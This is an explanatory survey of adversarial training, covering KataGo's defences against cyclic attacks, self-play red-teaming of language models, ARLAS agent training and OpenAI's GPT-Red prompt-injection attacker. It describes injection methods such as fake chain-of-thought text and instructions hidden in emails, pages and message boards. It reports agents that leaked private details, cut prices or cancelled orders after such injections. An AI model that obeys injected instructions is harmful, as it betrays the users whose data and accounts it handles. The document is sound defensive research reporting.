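Training attackers to find exploits took 5,114 GPU-days across the nine rounds, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days used to train KataGo to resist them. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight never became effective against KataGo when it used even modest search, and the researchers stopped training them partly to save compute. KataGo therefore trained against weak opponents in some later rounds. Training the attackers for longer in those rounds might have made KataGo more robust, but would have used more compute.

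The defence carried over to some unseen attacks. The cyclic attacker trained against the December 2023 network won only 5% of games against the nine-round network, which had never played it. But the two defended networks still shared a weakness. The last attacker from the nine rounds, which had never played the December 2023 network, won 36% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

### Replacing the network

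The cyclic attack also works against other strong Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Most or all of them use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails when the group is a large ring.

Tseng and colleagues tested this idea with a vision transformer, a network that can directly compare distant parts of the board. They trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days, without any attack positions. With enough search it played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals. But at 512 visits it lost 2.5% of games to the original cyclic attacker, which had never trained against it. After further training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

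The failure also occurred on smaller boards. In one position on an 11-by-11 board, Black was winning, but the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning at 512 visits. When the researchers swapped a single stone to break the ring, the estimate for White correctly fell to 2%. With 2,048 visits, the network also evaluated the original position correctly.

Convolution is therefore not the only cause of the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might do better. The experiment is weaker evidence about how little compute an attack on a transformer would need. Including its earlier training against KataGo, the attacker used 4.7 times as much compute as the transformer. The additional training alone took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer.

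### Costlier attacks and more search

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. The table gives the attacker's win rate in percent at three levels of search by the defended program. The compute column compares the attacker's total training compute with that of the network it attacks.

| Network | Attacker | Compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 10% | – | 97 | – |
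| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | – | 47 | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91 | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | – | 65 | 27 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger rings | 9% | – | 75 | 56 |
| After nine rounds | Last-round cyclic | 26% | – | 59 | 42 |
| After nine rounds | Fresh cyclic | 5% | 81 | 4 | – |
| After nine rounds | Retrained original | 9% | 91 | 5 | – |
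| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78 |

No attacker did as well against a defended KataGo at 4,096 visits as the original attacker did against the undefended one. The gain is clearest against the fresh and retrained attackers, which almost always lost to the nine-round network at 4,096 visits. More search also weakened every attack the researchers tested at several search levels. However, this defence takes a lot of computation, since 65,536 visits per move require 128 times as much search as 512.

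The low figures at 4,096 visits may be partly due to attackers that stopped improving too soon. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a method that worked against strong versions of KataGo. The fresh attacker's progress had also stalled when the researchers stopped training it, and its training curve can't be used to tell whether more training would have led to a similar jump. The last-round attacker shows that the nine-round network had a weakness at that level of search.

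Searching more than KataGo does not fully explain the attackers' wins. Each attacker used 600 visits per move, but only about half ran KataGo's large network, and the rest ran the attacker's much smaller one. Even with no search, the gift attacker and the two that trained separately against the nine-round network won between 13% and 29% of games against defended networks using 512 visits.

The defended programs did poorly on all three measures. None was human-robust, because an amateur could avoid every one of these blunders by capturing the group inside the ring or declining to offer the gift. Attackers were trained with far less compute than the versions of KataGo they beat. Against the strongest attackers, each defended program needed more extra search than it would need to beat a copy of itself, though extra search worked well against the gift attacker and the fresh attacker.

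Compute also doesn't fully measure how hard an attack is, because a person can copy an attack that a computer has already found. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one cyclic attack on the December 2023 network at 512 visits. With the larger rings, Pelrine beat the same network on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The transformer was the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits. The gift attack was harder to copy, and Pelrine managed it only when KataGo used a single visit.

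The nine rounds reduced ordinary playing strength slightly. At 4,096 visits, the final network was 107 Elo points weaker than the 2022 KataGo and lost 66% of games against it, but it was still over 1,100 points above the highest human rating. The defence took about 6,600 GPU-days, including training the original attacker, which added 31% to the compute KataGo had already used. Training the new attacker that beat the final network at 512 visits took about 1,400 GPU-days. Wu's training on attack positions probably reduces strength much less, since it changes so few games, but there is no matching version of KataGo trained without those positions to compare.

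### Why the defences did not generalise

Since convolution cannot be the sole cause of the vulnerability, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. Idealised forms of self-play lead in theory to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo trains against an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots. If neither side can attack a ring, neither learns that rings can be in danger. Getting stronger does not correct this. The transformer became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it got better at Go.

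In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu (posting as lightvector) argued that Go programs share one faulty generalisation about which groups are alive. Another player, RobertJasiek, objected that nobody had examined the networks closely enough to know what they had generalised. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence by comparing KataGo's internal activations on two positions that differed by one stone, only one of which contained a ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then diverged sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Training on attack positions changed the same channels. This links these channels to the weakness but does not show what rule they compute.

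Self-play cannot be the whole explanation, because the nine-round network played thousands of games against opponents that did attack rings. It learned to beat each version of the attack without learning what they had in common. A person would treat rings of different sizes, positions and inner shapes as nearly the same problem, but each variation could be a new problem for the network. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training includes too few kinds of opponent and that networks generalise too little from those it does include.

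Any fixed attack is easy to defend against, so a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the important variations, but researchers would need a much more efficient way to find them. Tseng and colleagues also suggest two other approaches. One is to train against a population of different opponents, which developers of language models have tried with past attackers. The other is to use methods that aim directly for an unexploitable strategy, which have produced strong players of poker and the board game Stratego. Another option is to update the program while it is in use. All the attackers here trained against a frozen network, and a program that learned from its losses would give them less time to perfect an exploit.

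### Newer networks

Later work has mostly changed the network's architecture. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, placed transformer blocks between convolutional ones. They trained a mixed network and a purely convolutional one, each with ten blocks, on a million games by strong human players. Both played the original cyclic attacker from 24 positions that already contained a ring, 30 times each. The attacker beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed one in 24%. The mixed network was also better at ordinary Go, winning 61% of games against a set of older KataGo networks, while the convolutional one won 54%.

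This result is promising because robustness and clean performance improved together without adversarial training. But the attack was static. Ju and colleagues used an attacker trained against KataGo and did not retrain it against the mixed network. Tseng and colleagues' pure transformer also did well against the original attacker, until they trained that attacker against the transformer.

The update log on KataGo's training site lists a larger type of network from May 2024 and a still larger one from April 2026. The notice *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, describes a later transformer-based KataGo design with stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Those are gains in ordinary play, and strength in ordinary play has been a poor guide to robustness in Go. Tseng and colleagues attacked smaller convolutional versions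 of KataGo, so measuring the robustness of the new networks would require training new attackers against them.

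## Language models trained together with their attackers

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a single language model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites requests to provoke a bad reply, and the defender replies to them. Their method, Self-RedTeam, which first appeared in June 2025, updates both sides at every step, whereas the automated defence of KataGo trained one side at a time while the other stayed frozen.

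Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The program draws requests from a collection of 26,000, half of them harmful and half harmless. Half of each kind go to the defender unchanged.
2. The attacker rewrites the rest. A harmful request has to stay harmful but look more innocent, and a harmless one has to stay harmless but look suspicious.
3. The defender replies. Both roles reason in private before they write, and neither has access to the other's reasoning.
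4. A separate classifier, WildGuard, judges whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
5. These three labels set the rewards for both roles, and the training algorithm updates the shared weights.

### Rewards and harmless requests

The defender earns h for a harmless reply and loses h for a harmful one. It also earns r for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses r for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's.

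| Request | Reply | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − r | h + r |
| Harmful | Refusal | h + r | −h − r |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | h + r | −h − r |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − r | r − h |

If every request were harmful, a defender could earn the maximum by refusing everything. When half are harmless, refusing everything earns an average of h, while deciding every request correctly earns h + r. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves that when an attack unfolds over several requests, a defender that always refuses still gets a perfect score if only harmful requests count.

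Both roles also earn a smaller reward for keeping their private reasoning separate from what they send, and the attacker earns another for preserving the intent of the original request. Without this second reward, the attacker could turn harmless requests into harmful ones and upset the balance.

### The equilibrium theorem

Liu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for a simplified version of this game. The judge gives each reply a score of −1 if it is unsafe, 0 if it is a refusal, and 0 or more if it is any other safe reply. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. According to the theorem, the defender's reply to every possible request is then safe. The proof takes four steps:

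1. Let V be the average score at equilibrium.
2. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which scores 0. Switching cannot help it at equilibrium, so V is at least 0.
3. Suppose some request gets an unsafe reply. The attacker could switch to sending only that request, which would bring the average down to −1.
4. Switching cannot help the attacker either, so V would have to be −1 or lower. This contradicts step 2, so no such request exists.

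The argument also works for the rewards in the table if h is larger than r, because every refusal then earns a positive reward and every harmful reply earns a negative one.

Step 3 assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to the same request, but language models usually pick their words partly at random. Wen, He and colleagues point out in *MAGIC* (2026) that the theorem guarantees safety only on average. For example, suppose V is 0 and a safe answer to some request scores 0.5. The defender could answer that request unsafely a third of the time and still average zero, so the attacker would gain nothing by sending it. Wen and colleagues prove a stronger result for a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best reply even to requests the attacker never sends. Most of this result follows directly from the definition, because an unsafe reply cannot be the best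 one when a refusal scores higher.

Training may also never reach an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues say the theorem does not guarantee that it will. Their trained models still gave harmful replies to 21% to 54% of the disguised harmful requests in one benchmark, so they had not reached the equilibrium the theorem describes.

The proof also assumes an attacker that can find any request that works, but a trained attacker starts from a limited collection of requests and rewrites them in ways it has learned. In Go, nine rounds of training against attacks still left weaknesses that a new attacker found.

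In the theorem, a reply is "safe" if the judge labels it safe. If WildGuard misses a kind of harm, training rewards the defender for producing it. Liu and colleagues tested whether their results depended on this one classifier. A model trained with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, also improved when scored by WildGuard, and other judges found fewer successful attacks too. The models therefore probably did not just learn the peculiarities of WildGuard, although all the judges could miss some of the same harms.

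Liu and colleagues treat the smaller rewards as limits on which strategies each side may use, and say that the theorem then applies unchanged. But these limits bar the defender from refusing harmless requests, which rules out the refuse-everything strategy in step 2. The proof would need a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses every harmful request and safely answers every harmless one. The training is meant to produce such a defender, so the proof cannot simply assume that one exists.

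Even if all the assumptions hold, a defender at equilibrium may be useless. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that refusing everything can be an equilibrium of the simplified game when the attacker sends only requests for which no answer would score above zero. The theorem is a reason to try self-play, but only experiments can show how safe and helpful the resulting model is.

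### Results on five models

Liu and colleagues trained five models. Four had already received ordinary safety training. These were Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The fifth was a copy of the Llama model that someone had altered so that it rarely refused. The study's 14 benchmarks are 11 fixed sets of requests and three programs that adapt their attacks.

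The table gives percentages before and after training. The disguised requests come from WildJailbreak, which also supplied the plain requests for training. The last column shows how often a language-model judge preferred the model's answers to those of a stronger model, corrected for answer length.

| Model | Harmful replies to disguised harmful requests | Disguised harmless requests answered | Conversation win rate |
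|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 99.1 → 24.0 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 19.7 → 16.3 |

The paper's abstract reports safety improvements of up to 95%. That figure matches the Llama model's results on plain harmful requests, where its rate of harmful replies was already low and fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On the disguised requests in the table, the reductions ranged from 38% to 76%.

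The four models with ordinary safety training became slightly more likely to refuse disguised harmless requests. On another benchmark, XSTest, they became slightly less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama trained with a rival method, latent adversarial training, gave harmful replies to 13.8% of disguised requests, compared with 19.2% for Self-RedTeam. But it answered only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 94.8% for the Self-RedTeam model.

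To keep the models good at conversation, Liu and colleagues combined the reinforcement learning with supervised training on each model's own earlier answers to harmless requests. Without the supervised training, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate fell to 21.0%. Adding it restored the win rate but raised the rate of harmful replies to disguised requests from 27.2% to 37.2%. Among Llama models trained without the supervised training, one that could reason privately before replying answered 85.2% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 52.8% for one that could not.

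None of the three adaptive programs took part in the training, so their attacks were new to the models. PAIR uses a language model to revise a request after each reply. Its success rate against the three Qwen models fell from 22–31% before training to 11–19% after. X-Teaming, which plans whole conversations that lead towards a harmful goal, succeeded against the largest Qwen model on 76% of 50 goals before training and still on 66% afterwards. The study did not train a new attacker against a finished defender, which is the test that KataGo's defences failed.

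### More varied attacks

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a frozen defender. Self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more varied in meaning. The researchers had a language model sort samples of both attackers' work into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against the frozen defender used one tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed context, 86% of the time. No tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacks.

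The effective number of tactics can summarise such a distribution. It is 2ᴴ, where H is the entropy in bits, and it equals n for an attacker that uses n tactics equally often. H was 0.90 for the attacker with the frozen opponent and 2.20 for self-play, which gives 1.9 and 4.6 effective tactics.

Against a frozen defender, a tactic that works once keeps working, so training doesn't push the attacker to find others. A defender that learns stops that tactic from working. However, self-play attacks were only about 4% more varied than those of an untrained attacker, so most of the 17.8% gap probably comes from the attacker trained against a frozen defender becoming repetitive. In preliminary experiments for *GPT-Red* (2026), a larger self-play system, attacks were more diverse when the attacker trained against several defenders, which suggests that training against only one also limits variety.

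### Fixed requests compared with a learning attacker

To test whether the defender benefits from an attacker that learns, Liu and colleagues trained other defenders on a fixed set of requests. In training, these defenders quickly reached near-perfect harmlessness and judged when to refuse better than the self-play defenders did, but they often did worse on benchmarks outside the training data.

The next table compares the two methods when both include the supervised training on harmless requests. In each cell, the first percentage is for fixed requests and the second is for self-play. The middle three columns show the percentage of harmful replies to three sets of disguised harmful requests, so lower is better.

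| Model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Disguised harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.5 / 53.9 | 19.3 / 17.8 | 32.8 / 33.0 | 98.5 / 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6 / 48.9 | 15.9 / 16.1 | 21.4 / 22.2 | 99.2 / 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.5 / 37.2 | 8.4 / 6.4 | 10.4 / 10.6 | 98.8 / 96.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 / 21.4 | 13.7 / 14.4 | 23.0 / 23.9 | 94.1 / 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 43.2 / 24.0 | 26.0 / 22.1 | 45.2 / 39.6 | 89.4 / 80.6 |

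Self-play did better than training on fixed requests on WildJailbreak for all five models, on HarmBench for three, and on DAN only for the Llama model with its refusals removed. It also made every model refuse more of the disguised harmless requests. Without the supervised training, self-play's advantage was larger on the Qwen models. The largest Qwen model's rate of harmful replies on WildJailbreak was 27.2% with self-play and 51.4% with fixed requests, and on DAN the rates were 4.0% and 12.2%. But without the supervised training, both versions of that model were much worse at conversation.

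Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, which the training data make plausible. The defender with fixed requests appears to have trained only on plain ones, so it could score well by recognising openly harmful wording. Similarly, the walking robot learned to resist pushes from one side only.

However, the self-play defender trained on disguised requests as well as plain ones, and on 50% more examples overall, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of letting the attacker learn. A frozen attacker that disguised requests might have provided much of the same benefit.

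Wen and colleagues tested this with their own method, MAGIC, which uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. They first taught the attacker 20 ways of rewriting requests. They then froze it in one version of the experiment and let it keep learning along with the defender in another. A third version had no attacker. The table shows the results, in percent, for the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

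| Training | Harmful replies to disguised harmful requests | Disguised harmless requests answered | XSTest harmless requests answered | Conversation win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| No attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Learning attacker | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

The defender trained against a learning attacker stayed useful, though it did not give the fewest harmful replies. The defender trained without an attacker refused about half of the disguised harmless requests, which suggests that it had learned to treat disguise as a sign of harm. The one trained against a frozen attacker refused more ordinary requests and became worse at conversation. This is a single experiment on one model, but it separates the effect of a learning attacker more cleanly than Self-RedTeam's comparison does. *Be Your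 Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) also reports that self-play, in a version that replays earlier experience, beats training on fixed attacks.

Self-play takes little extra compute at this scale. It took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed requests, in line with the larger number of examples. But with supervised training included, the two methods took about the same time on Llama, and self-play took about 15% longer on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A full run generally took two to four hours on four H200 graphics processors.

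### One model or two

Using one model for both roles saves memory, but training one role also affects the other because they share the same weights. When an attack succeeds, the attacker's update makes the model more likely to write that request, while the defender's update makes it less likely to give the harmful reply. La Malfa and colleagues argue that sharing weights weakens the attacker, so the defender trains against weaker attacks. They instead keep the original model frozen and train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, for each role.

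The separate adapters produced stronger attackers, but not reliably stronger defenders. Against the original Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the adapter-trained attackers succeeded on 35% and 24% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers. On WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, the smallest model gave harmful replies 72.1% of the time with separate adapters, compared with 88.5% with Self-RedTeam. For the two larger models, the rate was 3 to 5 percentage points higher with the adapters than with Self-RedTeam.

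Liu and colleagues found a more visible side effect of sharing weights. In a sample from training, Llama's attacker refused to write an attack about 25% of the time, apparently because the model's safety training carried over into that role. The Qwen attackers refused about 0.1% of the time or less. Llama's defender still improved, but it trained against fewer real attacks than intended.

MAGIC's two full models take more memory than either approach. In tests on HarmBench with GPT-4o as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with MAGIC resisted five automated attack methods better than Self-RedTeam's version. The most effective method still succeeded against it 55% of the time, compared with 67% against Self-RedTeam's version and 75% against the original model.

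An attacker with separate weights can still narrow to a few strategies. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which also trains an adapter for each role, stops training when the attacker's reward levels off. Training further risks fitting the defender to only those few strategies.

### Training an agent against all earlier attackers

An attacker can also switch between known attacks instead of finding new ones. Suppose an agent learns to resist pattern A, so the attacker moves to pattern B. While the agent learns to resist B, it may forget how to handle A, and the attacker can then return to A. The two could repeat this cycle indefinitely without the agent becoming more robust overall.

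Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this with population-based training in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*. Their method, ARLAS, saves a copy of the attacker at every stage, and in each new training run the agent faces one picked at random from all the saved copies. The attacker trains only against the latest agent, so it gains nothing from tricks that work only on older versions.

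The agent uses web pages to complete tasks in BrowserGym, a simulated environment, and its instructions include invented private details such as a password. At each step, the attacker adds a prompt injection to the page, trying to make the agent enter some of those details. A run ends in one of three ways:

| Outcome | Agent's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks private details | −1 | +1 |
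| The agent completes the task | +1 | −1 |
| The agent fails or runs out of steps | −1 | −1 |

Both sides can lose, as the last row shows, so the game is not quite zero-sum, although Wang and colleagues describe it that way. That row serves the same purpose as Self-RedTeam's harmless requests, because an agent that avoids leaks by doing nothing still loses. It also gives the attacker no reward for merely disrupting the task.

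Both models initially failed too often to learn much from trial and error, so the researchers first trained them to imitate successful runs by larger models. The table shows how Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, then did on new BrowserGym tasks. The attacker is the last and strongest one from the training, and the figures are percentages of tasks.

| Agent | Leaked details, attacked | Completed task, attacked | Completed task, no attack |
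|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 15 | 38 |
| After imitation | 53 | 22 | 50 |
| After reinforcement learning | 37 | 33 | 56 |

Imitation produced most of the improvement in ordinary tasks, but nearly all the reduction in leaks came from reinforcement learning. Performance without attacks also rose, but a version trained on the tasks without an attacker completed 59% of them, slightly more than ARLAS did. The rise is therefore not evidence that resisting attacks made the agent more capable.

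In a separate comparison, the ARLAS agent leaked details in 34% of attacked tasks, compared with 41% for an agent always trained against the latest attacker and 39% for one trained against an attacker that had frozen weights but could revise its failed attempts. ARLAS had an advantage in this test because the attacker came from its own training. Averaged over four attackers, the leak rates were 12% for ARLAS and 15% for each of the other two agents. Keeping earlier attackers therefore seems to help only modestly.

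The gains were smaller still on AgentDojo, a benchmark with different tasks and prompt injections. ARLAS reduced successful attacks on Gemma from 6.3% to 5.4% of attacked tasks and raised task completion from 24.4% to 25.8%. The agent trained only against the latest attacker did slightly worse than the original model on both measures.

The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was already harder to attack before ARLAS training, and the training did not make it more secure against the strongest attacker. That attacker obtained private details in 12% of tasks from the original model and 17% from the fully trained one, though the trained agent completed more tasks.

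## Browser and office agents trained against automated attackers

ARLAS trained fairly small models on simulated web tasks, and little of the benefit carried over to AgentDojo. Companies that sell agents can train much larger models against much stronger attackers, and can retrain whenever a new attack appears. OpenAI has published the most about its method, beginning with its Atlas browser agent in December 2025. Google has outlined a similar method, and Anthropic has published test results for its Claude models.

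### The Atlas retraining loop

Another language model wrote the email that made the Atlas agent resign on its user's behalf. OpenAI trained this attacker by reinforcement learning to produce prompt injections, then trained the agent to resist them. The loop goes as follows:

1. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the injection, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
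3. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection. It repeats this several times before settling on a final version, and learns from its successes and failures.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the best attacker, giving priority to attacks that still work.

The attacker learns much more from the record in step 2 than whether an attempt worked. The record includes the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot read, so OpenAI can train the agent against a more thorough search for attacks than most real attackers could run.

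OpenAI trained its automated attacker with reinforcement learning because an attack on a browser agent may succeed or fail only after many steps. The attacker led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated attackers got a model to produce a particular phrase or make one wrong tool call. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

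By the time of the announcement, all Atlas users had a version of the agent trained in this loop. If OpenAI sees criminals using a new technique, it can imitate the technique in the simulator and train against that too. The announcement is evidence that a company can run such a loop on a live product, but it includes no attack success rates from before or after the retraining and no results on ordinary tasks, so it doesn't show how well the loop works.

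### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, gives some figures for a larger version of the same idea. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, learned by self-play against a varied group of language models that were learning to defend themselves. OpenAI built a large set of realistic training settings, each of which specifies what the attacker controls, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and what counts as a successful attack. The Hacker News (2026) lists examples that include fraudulent payment instructions, theft of cloud-service credentials and switching off two-factor authentication.

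GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure. As in ARLAS, the defenders had to both resist the attack and finish their original task.

OpenAI brought in GPT-5.6, the model it meant to sell, only after the self-play had ended. It used the finished GPT-Red to write prompt injections and trained GPT-5.6 on them. GPT-Red can revise an attack after seeing how a model responds, but it had stopped learning by then. OpenAI partly makes up for this across releases. Over the previous six months, it had trained a series of increasingly strong attackers and used them in training every production model since GPT-5.3.

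OpenAI says the compute for GPT-Red was on the scale of some of its largest post-training runs, which turn a model trained on raw text into a usable product, but it gives no number. Finding attacks also took a lot of compute in the nine rounds of KataGo training, far more than learning to resist them. A company can reuse a good attacker on several models, though. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red because its skills would also be useful to criminals.

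### How good the attacker is

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1, an older model, on a copy of the scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, and human testers found one in 13%. None of the scenarios had been part of GPT-Red's training, so it had learned something about attacking that carries over to new situations. The announcement does not include the number of attempts each side made, and more attempts can raise these rates because a single success counts a scenario as broken.

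Two smaller tests used working agents. In the first, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulated copy. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. In the second, GPT-Red attempted ten unfamiliar data-theft tasks against a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. It succeeded on more of them than GPT-5.5 did when OpenAI simply instructed that model to attack, and it used fewer tokens.

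All three results measure the attacker, GPT-Red. They are a reason to expect its attacks to be useful training data, but they cannot show that a model trained on those attacks is secure.

### Results for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI distinguishes direct prompt injections, in which the user writes a message to override the developer's instructions, from indirect ones, in which an attacker places instructions in third-party content, as in the resignation email. The best-known GPT-Red results are for direct injections, but indirect ones are the main danger for an agent that reads email and web pages.

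GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. It failed on 3.77% of the indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, failed on slightly fewer indirect injections (3.32% and 2.94%), so the most capable model was not the most robust against them.

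OpenAI continued the GPT-Red training with its next flagship model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, adds attacks from other sources. The table gives attack success rates in percent, by source.

| Source of the attacks | Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technique found by an early GPT-Red | Direct injections of that one type | over 95 (GPT-5.1) | under 10 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
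| GPT-Red | Direct injections | 0.05 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.01 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| GPT-Red | Indirect injections | 3.77 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.21 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Gray Swan, a security company | Indirect injections, up to 15 attempts | 27.0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 8.5 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| OpenAI's test designers | Instructions on a simulated message board | 52 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0 (GPT-6 Astra) |

The technique in the first row is "fake chain-of-thought", in which the attacker plants text that imitates the model's private reasoning. OpenAI had known about it for several model generations and had been training on the attacks its attackers produced throughout that time. The fall from over 95% to under 10% therefore mostly shows that training works against an attack that was part of the training.

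The 0.05% is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI measured it in settings kept out of training, so GPT-5.6 had not simply memorised the training examples. But the attacker was the one GPT-5.6 had trained against. In Go, the original attacker also failed almost completely against the defended networks until researchers trained it further. The announcement includes no test of GPT-5.6 against an attacker trained further in this way. OpenAI reports that further self-play has found new threats that break existing models, and that more training then helped against those too.

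OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often on the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark as its best model from four months earlier, which The Hacker News identifies as GPT-5.5. This result is harder to interpret because the announcement doesn't say who or what wrote the benchmark's attacks and gives only the ratio, not the two failure rates.

### Attacks from other sources

Gray Swan's benchmark is a better test of generalisation because its 1,810 attacks come from public contests rather than from GPT-Red. The attack success rate fell by a factor of about 3 on this benchmark between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, compared with about 18 on GPT-Red's indirect injections.

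The two rates count different things. Gray Swan's is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works, while GPT-Red's is an average over single attempts. That does not explain the gap, though. With a success rate of p per attempt, and if attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

For GPT-Red's indirect injections, this gives 44% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 3% against Astra, still a 14-fold fall. The improvement was therefore much larger against the attacker used in training than against other people's attacks. But the threefold fall against those other attacks is a real gain and the best evidence in the table that the robustness extends beyond GPT-Red.

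Some of that gain may not come from training, because OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards enabled and Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in many other ways. The attacks were also static, so a contestant who could practise on Astra might succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

The message-board test shows that a model can resist one attacker and still be vulnerable to other attacks. OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task and let it find a stored message board, where messages urged it to disclose private information or approve access it shouldn't. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, although it resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect injections. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not a typical rate. Astra read or used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had also changed other parts of Astra's training, including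 how it teaches the model to stay within its instructions, so training against GPT-Red may not explain the improvement.

OpenAI went further in its tests of jailbreaks, where the user tries to get forbidden help. It kept some automated attackers out of training. One wrote half the prompts in a fixed test set. Others, which OpenAI describes as quite different from the training attackers, held conversations with the model and changed tactics based on its answers. Astra resisted both kinds of attacker better than earlier models did, without the classifiers that protect it in production. This is direct evidence that robustness can extend to an unseen, adaptive attacker, though OpenAI built both the test and training attackers, and a jailbreak differs from an instruction hidden in an email.

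Robustness also varies within a model family. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra. Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections, the same as Astra, but let through 2.87% of indirect ones, more than ten times Astra's rate. A customer who reads only the flagship model's results could badly underestimate the risk of using another model in the family.

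### Did ordinary performance suffer?

OpenAI checked GPT-5.6 with tests of general ability and with tasks designed to reveal unnecessary refusals. It reports that normal capabilities were unaffected.

However, the announcement gives no scores and doesn't name the model that OpenAI used for comparison. It also doesn't compare GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. In that kind of comparison, the ARLAS agent lost three percentage points on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's statement makes a large loss unlikely, but other improvements between two generations of a commercial model could easily hide a three-point loss.

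### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's models have done well on Gray Swan's benchmark. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on it. Claude Opus 5 then did better still in July. The Decoder, a news site, gives these success rates after 15 attempts:

| Model | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8 |
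| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6 |
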